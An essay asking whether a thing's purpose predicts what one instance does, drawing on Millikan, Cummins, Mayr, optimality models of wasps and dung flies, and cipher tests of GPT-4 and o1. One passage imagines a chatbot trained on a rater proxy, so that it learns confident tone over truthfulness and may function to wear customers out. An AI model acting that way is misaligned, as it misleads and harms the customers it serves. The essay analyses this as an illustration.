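# Whether knowing what a system is for lets us predict what one instance of it will do

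## What a claim about purpose says, and what a prediction needs

People describe many things by what they are for. A heart is for pumping blood, and a customer-service chatbot is for answering customers' questions. These descriptions are useful largely because they leave out so much. Someone can know what a heart is for without knowing how heart muscle contracts. Philosophers have argued for more than sixty years about what it means to say that something is for a purpose. A related dispute is whether knowing what a kind of thing is for lets us predict what one heart, animal or chatbot will do in a particular situation.

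A household smoke alarm shows why there is room for dispute. Its purpose is to sound when smoke reaches it. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), the philosopher Ruth Millikan remarks that she can confidently predict that it will do so without any idea of what is inside it, and such predictions are usually right. But an alarm with a working sensor, circuit and siren will stay silent if its battery is flat. It is still a smoke alarm, and its purpose is still to sound when smoke reaches it, which is why its owner ought to change the battery. Knowing the state of the battery would have corrected the prediction, but that fact is not part of what the alarm is for.

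A functional claim is a statement of what something is for, given its history. It ties an effect to a kind of thing. But to predict what an individual will do, we need to know about that individual, its situation, and how its mechanism, meaning its present internal organisation, turns that situation into behaviour.

### Three senses of "function"

The sense of "function" that depends most on history is selected-effect function, the effect that led selection to favour earlier copies of a trait and so explains why the trait exists now. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping sound, but ancestral hearts spread because they pumped, so pumping is their function. Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's 1973 article with reorienting the discussion and reads much of the later literature as a refinement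 of it, while conceding that several of the writers involved resist that reading. One of them, Millikan (1989), denies in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that her account overlaps with Wright's, since his "because" does not refer to the past.

Her definition does. Roughly, an item has a function F if it is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, and it exists because they did. An item also gets the function F from its producer if the producer has the function of getting F done and normally does so by making items like this one. Her definition covers learned behaviours and tools as well as organs.

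Two of her cases show that this kind of function does not depend on what a thing can currently do. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function, just as a can opener that cannot open cans is still a can opener. She also imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person, newly formed by a cosmic accident. The thing in its chest would circulate blood, but it would have no function because it has no ancestors. A cardiologist who examined the person and the double would make the same forecast for both.

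Millikan still argues that, in the actual world, having the right present organisation is an infallible sign of having a function, because nothing remotely as intricate as a human body has ever turned up without the right sort of history. The smoke alarm's owner was reasoning in the opposite direction, from the alarm's purpose to what it will do now. Millikan doesn't guarantee that inference, because in her account the right history is enough to give a thing a purpose, even if it lacks the corresponding dispositions.

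Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, left history out of his account of function. On this account, which later writers call the causal-role account, a part has a function relative to an analysis of something the larger system can do. The part's function is to do φ if and only if it can do φ in that system and the analysis adequately explains the system's capacity partly by appeal to that fact. The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes. A different analysis can yield a different function. Cummins allows that if some psychological disposition depended on the sound of the heartbeat, it would not be odd to call the heart a noise-maker.

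A causal-role claim supports a prediction more firmly than a selected-effect claim does, because something has the function of pumping in the causal-role sense only if it can pump. But we can't justifiably make that claim about a particular heart until we know that it can pump, so the claim is little help in finding out whether it can.

The third thing people may mean by a system's purpose is what its designer intended. A natural heart has no designer, but the makers of an artificial heart meant it to pump, whether or not it works. Cummins sets intentions aside because makers can intend a device to prevent accidents and still build one that cannot. He lists complex computers among the things whose real functions are likely to differ from their intended ones. Millikan makes a similar observation about the circuit diagram that comes with a clothes dryer. The diagram describes the dispositions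 the manufacturer intended the dryer to have, and it is printed because the dryer may one day lack them.

### Tinbergen's four questions

A biologist can ask other questions about a trait besides what it is for. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, expanded the biologist Ernst Mayr's division between "how" and "why" questions into four questions. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* phrases them as how a trait works, how it develops, what it is for and how it evolved.

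*Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) uses fever as an example, and textbook physiology supplies the answers. The mechanism starts when immune cells detect an infection and release chemical signals. These lead a region at the base of the brain to hold the body at a higher temperature, and the patient shivers until the blood has warmed. The response is not fully developed at birth, since newborns often run no fever even when they are seriously ill. Its function is to fight infection. Warmth slows some microbes and speeds up parts of the immune response, which gave feverish animals an advantage. The response seems to have evolved before warm blood, since infected fish and lizards move to warmer places.

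Nesse groups mechanism and development together as "proximate" explanations, and function and ancestry as evolutionary ones. *Four principles of bio-musicology* describes the same division. Proximate factors help explain why a particular organism does something, while evolutionary or "ultimate" factors explain how and why a capability arose in a species. A nurse who wants to know whether a patient will be feverish tonight will therefore ask about the patient's age, the infection and the paracetamol he took at six o'clock, since fever has the same function whatever the answers are.

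Tinbergen held that his four questions are logically distinct and that their answers complement one another. *Through Time and Across Traits*, an article on explanations of human evolution, repeats his point that many apparent disagreements disappear once people see that they are answering different questions. That is surely right about many disagreements, but the answer to one question can still be evidence about the answer to another. For example, a detective who knows either who committed a burglary or why is usually closer to knowing the other.

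### How developers train a chatbot, and what they train it for

The program behind a chatbot is a language model, essentially a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text while an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next. The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the same kind of adjustment on a smaller collection of examples of the conduct they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a procedure gives each one a numerical reward. The procedure may use human raters, a second model that imitates them, or a program that checks whether a calculation is right. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to strengthen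 whatever produced the high-scoring answers and weaken whatever produced the low-scoring ones.

Suppose a firm trains a chatbot in this way to give truthful answers about its products. "What it was trained for" could mean what the developers wanted, which was for customers to get true answers. It could mean the formal objective, the quantity the algorithm is designed to raise, which in the reinforcement stage might be the expected score from a model that imitates raters. Or it could mean the behaviour actually reinforced, which is whatever earned high scores in the training conversations. If the raters seldom looked anything up and liked a confident tone, training strengthened confidence, and it strengthened truthfulness only to the extent that confident answers were also true. Confidence was then a proxy, something that accompanies the desired outcome but can also occur without it. Saying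 that the firm trained its chatbot to be truthful would be correct about the developers' intention but wrong, or at best half right, about the behaviour reinforced. Anyone who bases a forecast on trained purpose therefore has to say which of these meanings they intend.

The senses of "function" that applied to the heart also apply to the chatbot, but here they can conflict more. Unlike a natural heart, the chatbot has a function that its designer intended. Its causal-role function depends on which larger system we are analysing. If we are explaining how the help desk copes with ten thousand enquiries a day, the chatbot's function may be to settle the easy ones, provided that it can. But if we are explaining how the firm keeps refunds down, its function may be to wear customers out, regardless of what anyone intended.

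The chatbot's selected-effect function, if it has one, comes from the reinforced behaviour, because that is the only case in which past performances explain why a present disposition exists. Millikan's definition covers learned behaviours, so the confident tone would have the function of pleasing raters. The definition also covers artefacts, through their makers, so the chatbot as a whole would have a function matching the developers' intention. One program could have both functions, and they could conflict. The formal objective doesn't fit neatly into any of the three senses. It is a specification that shapes the model only through the scores that particular answers happened to receive.

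### One organism, one model, one run

An instance is one member of a kind, and with AI systems it is easy to lose track of which member a sentence is about. In biology, an instance is usually one organism, such as a patient or a mouse. In AI, it may be one trained model, meaning one particular set of parameters. It may also be one run of that model, a single conversation or task in which the parameters stay fixed while the model processes the text it is given. Thousands of runs of one model can happen at once, all with the same parameters. Their outputs can differ because they receive different text, and also by chance, since the program usually picks each next word at random according to probabilities the model computes.

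Statements about training purpose apply to a model, or to a whole series of models that a firm has trained for the same job, but a customer cares about a single run. To predict that run from the purpose, we need to know both whether this model acquired the disposition its purpose would suggest and whether it will show that disposition in this conversation. The same is true of organisms. A mouse may or may not have the normal fear of cats, and if it does, it may or may not show it this evening. Unlike a mouse, however, a single model can run as thousands of exact copies at once.

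### How strong a licence

Millikan argues that when we say what a purposive thing is disposed to do, we always silently assume "normal conditions". We don't expect a desk lamp to light when it is unplugged, or a mouse to run from a cat while somebody is holding it under water. She concludes that normal conditions have to be defined by history. For a mouse, they are something like the conditions in which earlier mice found themselves when their dispositions actually helped them to survive. Normal conditions can't be defined as those in which a thing works properly, because it would then be empty to say that things work properly in normal conditions. They can't be average conditions either. If somebody threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average condition for a mouse would be a vacuum, and the remaining mouse's main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode. Nor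 can they be the best possible conditions for a mouse, because those include a world without cats.

Conditions can be normal in this sense without being usual. They may have become rare, and even when the trait was doing best, it may have failed more often than it succeeded. Millikan points out that a typical mating display may well attract no mate, and a typical distraction display may fail to distract the predator. For an alarm, the corresponding conditions are those its makers assumed, such as a charged battery. For a trained model, the nearest equivalent is the range of situations in which the reinforced behaviour was rewarded.

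To state how strongly a purpose might support a prediction, let F be the claim that things of this kind are for doing E in situation S. Let B be the prediction that this instance, which is now in S, will do E, and let N be the statement that conditions are normal.

- Entailment: given F, B must be true. A single silent alarm with a flat battery is enough to refute this.
- Probability: P(B | F) is high, even for someone who knows nothing about the conditions.
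- Probability under normal conditions: P(B | F, N) is high, and nothing follows about cases in which N is false.

The conditional version still stops short of certainty, because an instance may be defective, as a diseased heart is in the healthiest of surroundings. It is connected to the unconditional version by the ordinary rule for combining probabilities:

P(B | F) = P(B | F, N) × P(N | F) + P(B | F, not N) × P(not N | F)

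Imagine a town where 99 in every 100 alarms with live batteries sound when exposed to smoke, no alarm with a flat battery sounds, and one alarm in five has a flat battery. The probability that a given alarm will sound when exposed to smoke is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 79 per cent. In a town where three alarms in five have flat batteries, it is about 40 per cent. The alarms have the same purpose in both towns. How often normal conditions hold is a separate fact, which someone has to establish by checking the batteries.

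A purpose can also raise the probability of a behaviour without making it high. A bird's dance is more likely to attract a mate if it is a mating display than if it is meant to warn off rivals, but most mating displays may still fail.

Four views differ over whether a thing's purpose entails what it will do, makes it probable, or makes it probable only under normal conditions. Those who hold that purpose predicts behaviour, as in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "design stance", reject entailment but think purpose makes behaviour probable, often even for an observer who has never looked inside the thing. Those who assign purpose to a different science accept claims about function as true but deny that they support any of these three kinds of prediction, because forecasting what an individual will do is work for people who study mechanisms. Those who hold that individuals carry out mechanisms,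 not purposes, accept a probability only under normal conditions, where what the mechanism does has matched what it is for in the past. Those who treat purpose as evidence about mechanism reject entailment but accept a probability, whether or not they limit it to normal conditions, to the extent that the purpose makes one internal organisation more likely than another and that organisation supports the forecast.

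## The view that purpose predicts behaviour

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it has a certain design and will behave accordingly. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and ask what such an agent would do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. The design stance is attractive because it takes little effort. Few people who rely on a smoke alarm could predict its behaviour from the physics of its sensor, or need to do so.

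Millikan points out that people use "design stance" to mean either predicting that a device will do its job or predicting how it will do it. The first requires knowing only what the job is, as with the smoke alarm, while the second requires knowing something about the device's design. A tournament chess computer is a harder case than the alarm. Its makers designed it to win, but Millikan thinks it would be risky to predict a win from that alone, and if two such computers play each other, at most one can win. A reasonable prediction would require knowing something about how the machine goes about winning, at least that its makers meant it to win by legal moves.

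Her own use of the term covers any prediction of what a thing will do based on what its design is meant to achieve. The forecaster may have only a specification, such as that a clock should show the correct time, or full drawings of how its wheels engage. The drawings allow a more detailed forecast, but like the clothes dryer's circuit diagram, they show only what the maker intended.

Millikan thinks that we can expect an animal to keep behaving sensibly only because we suppose that natural selection, or something that selection produced, shaped it to do so. Purpose may seem unnecessary for predicting simpler behaviour. If the alarm sounded the last five times somebody burnt the toast, it will probably sound next time, whatever it is for. But Millikan compares an animal's more complicated behaviour to a sheet of paper of which we can see only one corner, where the ink marks look like the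 odd arrangement of streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would be rash to conclude that the rest of the sheet looks like the rest of Stockholm, unless we thought that somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, we only ever see a tiny part of the pattern of an animal's behaviour, and there are many more ways to produce a brief appearance of good sense than to have the real thing.

This is perhaps the best philosophical argument for the view, because it applies even to people who think they are only extrapolating from past behaviour. But it helps little with a particular forecast. Knowing that the sheet is a map of Stockholm helps us predict the hidden streets only if we know Stockholm. Similarly, to predict what an animal will do, we would need to know which behaviour best serves the purpose, and biologists have a way of calculating that.

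### Calculating the best behaviour

Dennett describes the intentional stance as a limiting case of the design stance, in which we assume only that "whatever the design is, it is optimal". Optimality models in biology express much the same assumption in numbers. The modeller chooses a quantity that selection should have increased, such as eggs fertilised per minute, lists the animal's options, and works out how much of the quantity each option yields. The modeller then predicts that the animal will take the option that yields most. If the best option depends on what other animals do, the modeller looks for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can beat once all the animals have adopted it.

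The modeller does not need to know which genes or nerves produce the behaviour. The usual rationale, given by Orzack and Sober (1994) in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, is that selection will overcome any genetic or developmental constraint on a trait that matters enough. Those who treat purpose as evidence about mechanism think this assumption is often false. The assumption is most plausible for traits closely tied to reproduction, such as the proportion of sons and daughters a mother produces, which is the subject of the model biologists most often cite as a success.

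W. D. Hamilton's 1967 theory of local mate competition applies to species such as certain small parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects. The sons mate where they hatch, and the mated daughters fly off to find new hosts. A mother can control the sex of her offspring because fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons. If she is the only mother in the patch, her sons compete only with one another to mate with their sisters. She does best to lay just enough sons to mate with all her daughters, because any further daughter will found another family and a further son would add nothing. When other mothers have laid in the same patch, her sons can also mate with those mothers' daughters, so she does better to lay more sons.

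To find out how many more, suppose that n mothers lay in one patch and that each lays the same number of eggs, which we count as one unit. Sons make up a fraction s of each mother's offspring, except for one mother, whose fraction is x. That mother's success, W, is the number of families her daughters start plus the number her sons father.

- Her daughters found 1 − x families.
- The patch contains M = x + (n − 1)s males and n − M females.
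- Her sons make up x/M of the males, so they father x(n − M)/M families.

Adding the two contributions gives

W = (1 − x) + x(n − M)/M = 1 − 2x + nx/M

and the rate at which her success changes as she lays more sons is

dW/dx = −2 + n(n − 1)s/M²

If s is stable, a mother who already does what everyone else does can't gain by changing, so this rate must be zero when x = s. In that case M = ns, and the equation becomes (n − 1)/(ns) = 2. The favoured share of sons is therefore

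s = (n − 1)/2n

The prediction for wasps needs a correction for inbreeding. If n equal broods mate at random, a daughter's chance of mating with her brother is 1/n, the figure used in *Female biased sex ratios under local mate competition* (1993). A male wasp has no father and gets all his genes from his mother, however she mated. A female gets half her genes from her father, and if he was her mother's brother, some of those genes are also copies of her mother's. Inbreeding therefore makes mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons. Hamilton in 1979, and Taylor and Bulmer in 1980, calculated that this reduces the share of sons that selection favours to (n − 1)(2n − 1)/[n(4n − 1)].

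| Mothers in the patch | Share of sons, simple formula | Share of sons, corrected for inbreeding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% |

For a lone mother, the formula gives zero sons, which in practice means the fewest needed to mate with her daughters. With very many mothers, it gives the familiar even split between sons and daughters.

A biologist can repeat the calculation for a single mother's circumstances, which tells us more about her than a formula for the average wasp would. John Werren did this in 1980 for *Nasonia vitripennis*, which lays its eggs on fly pupae. He studied females that laid on a pupa after another female had. Suppose that a tenth of the first female's offspring are sons. By the simple calculation, without the correction, a second female who lays only a tenth as many eggs should produce all sons, because they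 can mate with the first female's many daughters. If she lays as many eggs as the first female, about 22 per cent should be sons, and if she lays twice as many, about 14 per cent. Werren found that second females shifted from nearly all sons towards mostly daughters as their share of the eggs grew, although individual broods scattered around the predicted curve.

Biologists have since extended the theory. Shuker, Pen and colleagues considered mothers who lay in the same patch at different times. Sons from later broods face less competition from their relatives, so a mother's best proportion of sons depends on when and where she lays. According to *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis*, organisms as different as malaria parasites and fig wasps adjust their sex ratios to local conditions.

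One extension of the theory predicts that a female who mated with her brother will lay fewer sons than one who mated with a stranger, because she is more closely related to her daughters. Experimenters found no such difference in *Nasonia*, even in groups of five females, where the predicted effect is larger and easier to detect. The females probably can't tell whether a mate is their brother, in which case they can't adjust their number of sons as the model assumed.

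### How long a dung fly should mate

The biologist Geoff Parker used the same kind of reasoning to predict how long male yellow dung flies mate. Females come to fresh cattle dung to lay their eggs. A male seizes a female as she arrives, mates with her and then guards her while she lays. She is almost always carrying sperm from earlier males, and he needs time to displace it. *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications* (Parker, 2021) describes how he measured what a male gains by continuing to mate. He irradiated some males with cobalt-60 so that the eggs they fertilised did not hatch, which let him work out which male had fertilised which eggs. On average, the last male to mate fertilised over 80 per cent of the eggs still to be laid, and his share rose the longer he mated.

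It rose more and more slowly, however, and the male could have spent the time looking for somebody else. Let g(t) be the number of eggs he fertilises by mating for t minutes, and let T be the average time he spends finding one female and guarding her. Over many matings, he fertilises

g(t)/(T + t)

eggs per minute. This rate is highest at the moment when one more minute with the present female adds no more than the average minute of his reproductive life, or in symbols when g′(t) = g(t)/(T + t). Ecologists call this the marginal value theorem, and they also use it to predict when an animal should leave a patch of food.

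When Parker put his field measurements into the formula, it gave a best duration of 42 minutes. The flies stopped after about 36, according to Simmons, Parker and Hosken (2020), in *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly*, so the prediction was too long by about a sixth. That is close for a calculation that did not include what makes a fly stop, but a model might come near a single average by luck.

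Predictions about how mating duration varies between flies are less likely to be right by luck. A small male transfers sperm more slowly than a large one and takes longer to find a female, so he should mate for longer, and he does. The early models greatly overestimated the times for the smallest males. In these models, incoming sperm directly pushed out the sperm already in storage. Simmons and colleagues report that tissue studies and isotope labelling later showed that sperm first enters a separate chamber, and movements of the female's ducts then carry it to the storage organs. When biologists put this into a simulation, its predictions came close to the observed times for males of every size. The flies' purpose, in the sense of what selection favoured, was the same in both models, and the predictions improved because biologists had studied the mechanism.

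For females arriving to lay, the revised model also correctly predicted the slope and starting point of the increase in mating time with female size. When a new male took over a female halfway through laying, mating time rose with the number of eggs she had left, but slightly less steeply than the model predicted.

### Predicting a language model's mistakes

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, apply this kind of reasoning to language models. They start with the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year and must find them months later. The related scrub jay relies much less on stored seeds, so we would expect the nutcracker to have the better spatial memory, and in experiments it did. They argue that the corresponding problem for a language model is predicting the next word of Internet text. They take the model's trained purpose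 to be the formal objective of pretraining, together with the text used for it. They leave later fine-tuning aside because pretraining lasts much longer and, they conjecture, shapes the model more.

"Embers of Autoregression" predicts that a language model will be more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and more accurate when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. It also predicts a smaller effect from the probability of the question. The prediction about answers is the most surprising. A coded message has one correct decoding, however unlikely anyone is to write that sentence. But a system that has learned to produce probable text may settle on a probable sentence when it is unsure of the right one.

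Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. When reversing a list of words, it was correct 97 per cent of the time for probable answers and 53 per cent for improbable ones. The rarity of the task also mattered. Shifts of 13 places are over a hundred times more common in Internet text than shifts of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not "exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply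 the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

These results are good evidence for the view, because nobody had to look inside GPT-4 to predict them. But the prediction depends on which trained purpose we choose. The formal objective of pretraining gives reason to expect that a message's wording will affect how well the model decodes it, while the developers' intention, roughly that the model should be a useful assistant, does not. The prediction is also less exact than Hamilton's, because it tells us which of two rates will be higher but not that they will be 51 and 13 per cent. Even when we know the measured rate, whether a single run of GPT-4 will succeed on a probable sentence is about as uncertain as a coin toss.

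Since GPT-4, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem in steps before answering, which gives those models a second formal objective. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early such model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. On all four tasks in which they varied the answer's probability, the model also tended to produce more hidden reasoning text before giving an improbable answer.

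The rarity of the task mattered much less than before. At first o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of the same task, but both may have been too easy for it. On a harder sorting test, which used only words beginning with "i", the model did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It also did better on shift ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but only when the answers were not highly probable. On acronyms, it was 100 per cent accurate when using the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent accurate when using the second letters, but it used far more reasoning text for the second letters.

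McCoy and colleagues consider these findings consistent with their approach, because developers had optimised o1 for reasoning and had probably also trained it extensively on next-word prediction. That seems fair, but they had also said beforehand that the new training might or might not make o1 less susceptible to the old errors. To make a definite forecast about a model with two formal objectives, we need to know how much each has shaped it, and we can't learn that from the objectives themselves.

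No comparable test of answer probability seems to have appeared for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, and newer work on ciphers is only indirectly relevant. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way of generating better instructions for language models. The method improved the reasoning of some weaker reasoning models. It helped most with the less common shifts, where earlier work had found lower accuracy, but this result concerns how rare the task is rather than how rare the answer is. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that every model it covers, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made many mistakes in decoding names under two of its ciphers. This is roughly what we would expect from the 2023 argument, since names are often improbable strings, but *CipherBank* attributes the mistakes to weaknesses in symbolic reasoning and in keeping track of distant parts of a text.

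Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for one shift over another, but all three models clearly preferred some shifts, and each had its own pattern of preferences. This fits the idea that language models fall back on what they have learned to find probable. However, we could not have predicted which shifts a given model prefers from the models' shared objective of next-word prediction. It is an open question whether today's strongest reasoning models still decode probable sentences better than improbable ones.

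### The charge of fitting the story afterwards

The best-known attack on this way of reasoning is Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the tapering spaces between arches that meet beneath a dome. Any dome set on arches produces them, but the ones in St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect made the spaces for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin thought that many biologists made the same mistake when they divided an organism into separate traits and proposed an adaptive story for each. They complained that these biologists explained any shortfall from the best design as a compromise with some other adaptation, and replaced any story that failed with another. Nothing an animal did could count against such a method, so its successes were weak evidence for it.

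In dung flies, for example, theory can predict either shorter or longer matings away from the dung. If every male is equally likely to meet virgin females in both places, matings away from dung should be shorter, because the female will probably mate again before she lays. If only some males habitually search elsewhere, their matings should be longer, because they may take longer to find a female. In experiments, matings without dung lasted 10 per cent longer, which Simmons and colleagues point out fits the second assumption. That assumption may well be right, since other studies suggest that the smallest males search away from the dung. But if the matings had been 10 per cent shorter, the first assumption could have explained that too.

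Stulp, Pollet and Barrett (2015), in *The not-always-uniquely-predictive power of an evolutionary approach…*, found similar weaknesses in two predictions that other researchers had presented as successes of evolutionary thinking about the mind. The first was that disgust should affect the immune system, because disgust is for avoiding disease. But the study drew on earlier findings that other scientists had obtained without reference to disgust or evolution. The second was that species able to tell red from green should use red signals more than species that cannot. Stulp and colleagues say that anyone who knew how the animals' eyes work could have predicted this without knowing what red signals are for. They don't deny that evolutionary theory is useful, but they argue that it isn't always needed for the predictions credited to it.

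John Maynard Smith, a leading user of optimality models, took Lewontin's earlier criticisms seriously in a 1978 review and said the most damaging was that the models are hard to test. In a later reply, *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology*, Parker and Maynard Smith (1990) argue that biologists use optimality models to better understand adaptations and the constraints on them, not to demonstrate that selection produces optimal solutions. On this account, the modeller assumes that selection has shaped the behaviour and tests particular ideas about the animal's options, costs and limits. When flies stop after 36 minutes instead of the predicted 42, the sensible conclusion is that one of those ideas is wrong.

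Gould and Lewontin could answer that revising the model after every failure was exactly what they complained about. Their complaint applies when a modeller adopts a new assumption only because it gives the observed answer, since the agreement is then no evidence for the model. The revised account of sperm displacement was legitimate because tissue studies and isotope labelling supported it, independently of the mating times it helped to explain.

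So the reply is a good defence of optimality models as a research method, but it is less help in deciding whether to trust the next forecast. A modeller who never counts a failed forecast against the assumption that selection shaped the behaviour can't count each successful one as support for it. We would need a record of forecasts that researchers fixed before they looked, including the failures. Hamilton's formula does well by this standard because it leaves so little to adjust to fit the observations. Anyone who knows how many mothers laid equal broods in a patch can calculate the predicted share of sons.

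### When forecasts from purpose succeed

The successful forecasts started from a purpose that somebody could express as a quantity. Hamilton counted families, Parker counted eggs per minute, and developers have to specify the objective of next-word prediction exactly to train a model. "Survival" or "being helpful" would have been too vague to put into an equation.

The wasps and flies also had a narrow and known range of options. A mother wasp can vary her share of sons from none to all, and a male fly can stop mating sooner or later. The wasp theory failed when it relied on females being able to respond to whether they had mated with a brother. A chess computer has a precise objective, but it has so many possible lines of play that we can't predict its next move from the objective alone.

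Finally, *Nasonia* females were laying on fly pupae and dung flies were meeting around cattle dung, in conditions much like those in which selection shaped their behaviour. These cases therefore support the claim that purpose makes behaviour probable under normal conditions better than they support the claim that it does so for an observer who knows nothing about the conditions. The cipher tests deliberately took language models away from the kind of text that was common in training. The models' training objective gave good reason to expect more mistakes, and to expect them to lean towards probable text, but nobody could have predicted from it that GPT-4 would reply with a sentence about the apocalypse.

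## The view that purpose belongs to a different science

Some biologists and philosophers would say that we shouldn't expect to predict what a system will do from its purpose, because a statement about what something is for is a statement about the past.

The argument for this view has five steps.

1. A functional claim says why a kind of thing exists: earlier members of the kind did something, and later members exist because they did it.
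2. Such a claim can be true even if most members of the kind never do that thing.
3. So the claim doesn't entail that any particular member will do it.
4. What a particular member does depends on its present dispositions and its situation, so anyone who wants to predict its behaviour needs to know about those.
5. Functional claims are therefore true, but they answer a question for a different science from the one that predicts individuals.

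Claims of this historical sort occasionally go by the name "biopragmatic", a rare label that means no more here than "functional".

Millikan gives the standard example for step 2. Sperm are for fertilising eggs, but "vanishingly few sperm actually do it" (University of Houston, *Meaning Lecture 8*, explaining her theory). A man releases many millions at a time, and usually none fertilises an egg. Fertilisation is still their function, because the rare successes of the past explain why sperm exist today.

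The materials for the argument come mainly from Mayr and Millikan, though neither of them draws quite such a strong conclusion.

### Mayr's two fields

Mayr (1961) argued in *Cause and Effect in Biology* that the word "biology" covers two largely separate fields. Biologists in one study how a thing operates, mostly by experiment, while those in the other look to its history to explain why it is there. Mayr called the first field "functional biology", although its subject is mechanism, and the second "evolutionary biology". What a trait is for, in the selected-effect sense, is a question for evolutionary biology.

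Mayr's example was a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes of its departure. The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Its species' history has given it genes that make it respond to certain signals, whereas the screech owl nesting next to it lacks them and stays. The days had become short enough to make the warbler ready to leave. Finally, a mass of cold air arrived that day with northerly winds. Mayr classed the shorter days and the cold air as proximate causes, and the lack of winter food and the inherited genes as ultimate causes. Someone who knew only that migration is for avoiding winter famine could have predicted that the bird would be gone by January, but would have needed to know about day length and the weather to predict the night it left.

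In another of his examples, forecasting from purpose gives the wrong answer. Biologists once explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Then a researcher named Gudernatsch found that tadpoles fed thyroid gland will grow legs at any age, even when they are much too young to live on land. Anyone forecasting from the purpose of legs would have expected those young tadpoles not to grow them yet.

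Mayr also denied that a good explanation has to yield predictions. He thought the theory of natural selection explains a great deal but can't make reliable predictions, except circular ones, such as that fitter individuals will leave more offspring on average. Jianhui Li counts this asymmetry between explanation and prediction among the five main principles of Mayr's philosophy. Six years after Mayr wrote this, Hamilton published his theory of sex ratios, whose predictions are not circular.

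Mayr also set a high standard for what counts as predictable. When two species of flour beetle live in the same flour, one always displaces the other. In hot, humid conditions *Tribolium castaneum* won all 30 trials, and in cool, dry conditions *Tribolium confusum* won all 20. Under intermediate conditions, Mayr says, the outcome is "indeterminate and hence unpredictable". But at 29°C and 70 per cent humidity, *castaneum* won 55 of 66 trials, so always predicting that it would win would have been right five times in six.

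His best-known remark about prediction has a similar weakness. He says we can predict that slightly more than 500 of the next 1,000 newborns will be boys, but can't predict the sex of a particular unborn child. That is true because the proportion is so close to half. If 950 of every 1,000 were boys, we could predict a particular child's sex fairly well. A statistical fact about a group gives us a probability for any member we know nothing else about, and whether that probability is useful depends on its value.

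Mayr himself was willing to predict features of an individual from its kind. Once he had identified a fly as *Drosophila melanogaster* from its bristles and the proportions of its face and eyes, he could predict many other things about its body and behaviour. A fly belongs to that species because of its ancestry, so a historical fact supports these predictions about one fly. But Mayr could have made them without knowing what any of the fly's features are for.

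### Millikan on what psychology studies

In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan places the core of psychology on the historical side, rather than with the sciences of how individuals work now. She starts from a thesis she defended in "Thoughts Without Laws" (1986) and elsewhere, that belief, desire and memory are categories like limb and eye, and that something belongs to such a category because of its selected-effect function. If so, she argues, the core of psychology, which she calls biopsychology, should describe biological norms. As with her normal conditions, what counts as the norm depends on history, not on what usually happens. For example, the average little fish is eaten by a bigger fish, but a biologist who studies the behaviour of little fish studies how they avoid being eaten.

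Millikan concludes that biopsychology is predictive "only accidentally", if at all. People differ from birth in temperament and ability, and chance probably affects which of several solutions to a problem a person finds. Biological norms also go unfulfilled much of the time, because behaviour depends on conditions outside the body, which are harder to control than those inside it. Predators typically fail many times for every meal they catch. Humans could be rational animals, in the sense that reasoning well is a biological norm for them, without reasoning well very often. Reasoning could have been selected for because it helped occasionally, provided that cruder habits prevented disaster when it failed.

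She accepts that people are good at predicting one another, but she thinks they mostly do it by "brute correlation". We know how people behave in theatres and at the grocer's, and we know our friends' habits. Without such regularities, she says, we predict badly, as when two friends lose each other at a crowded fair and each tries to guess where the other will look. This example is weaker than it seems, because each friend's best move depends on what the other expects her to do, so even understanding the other's mind completely might not tell her where to go.

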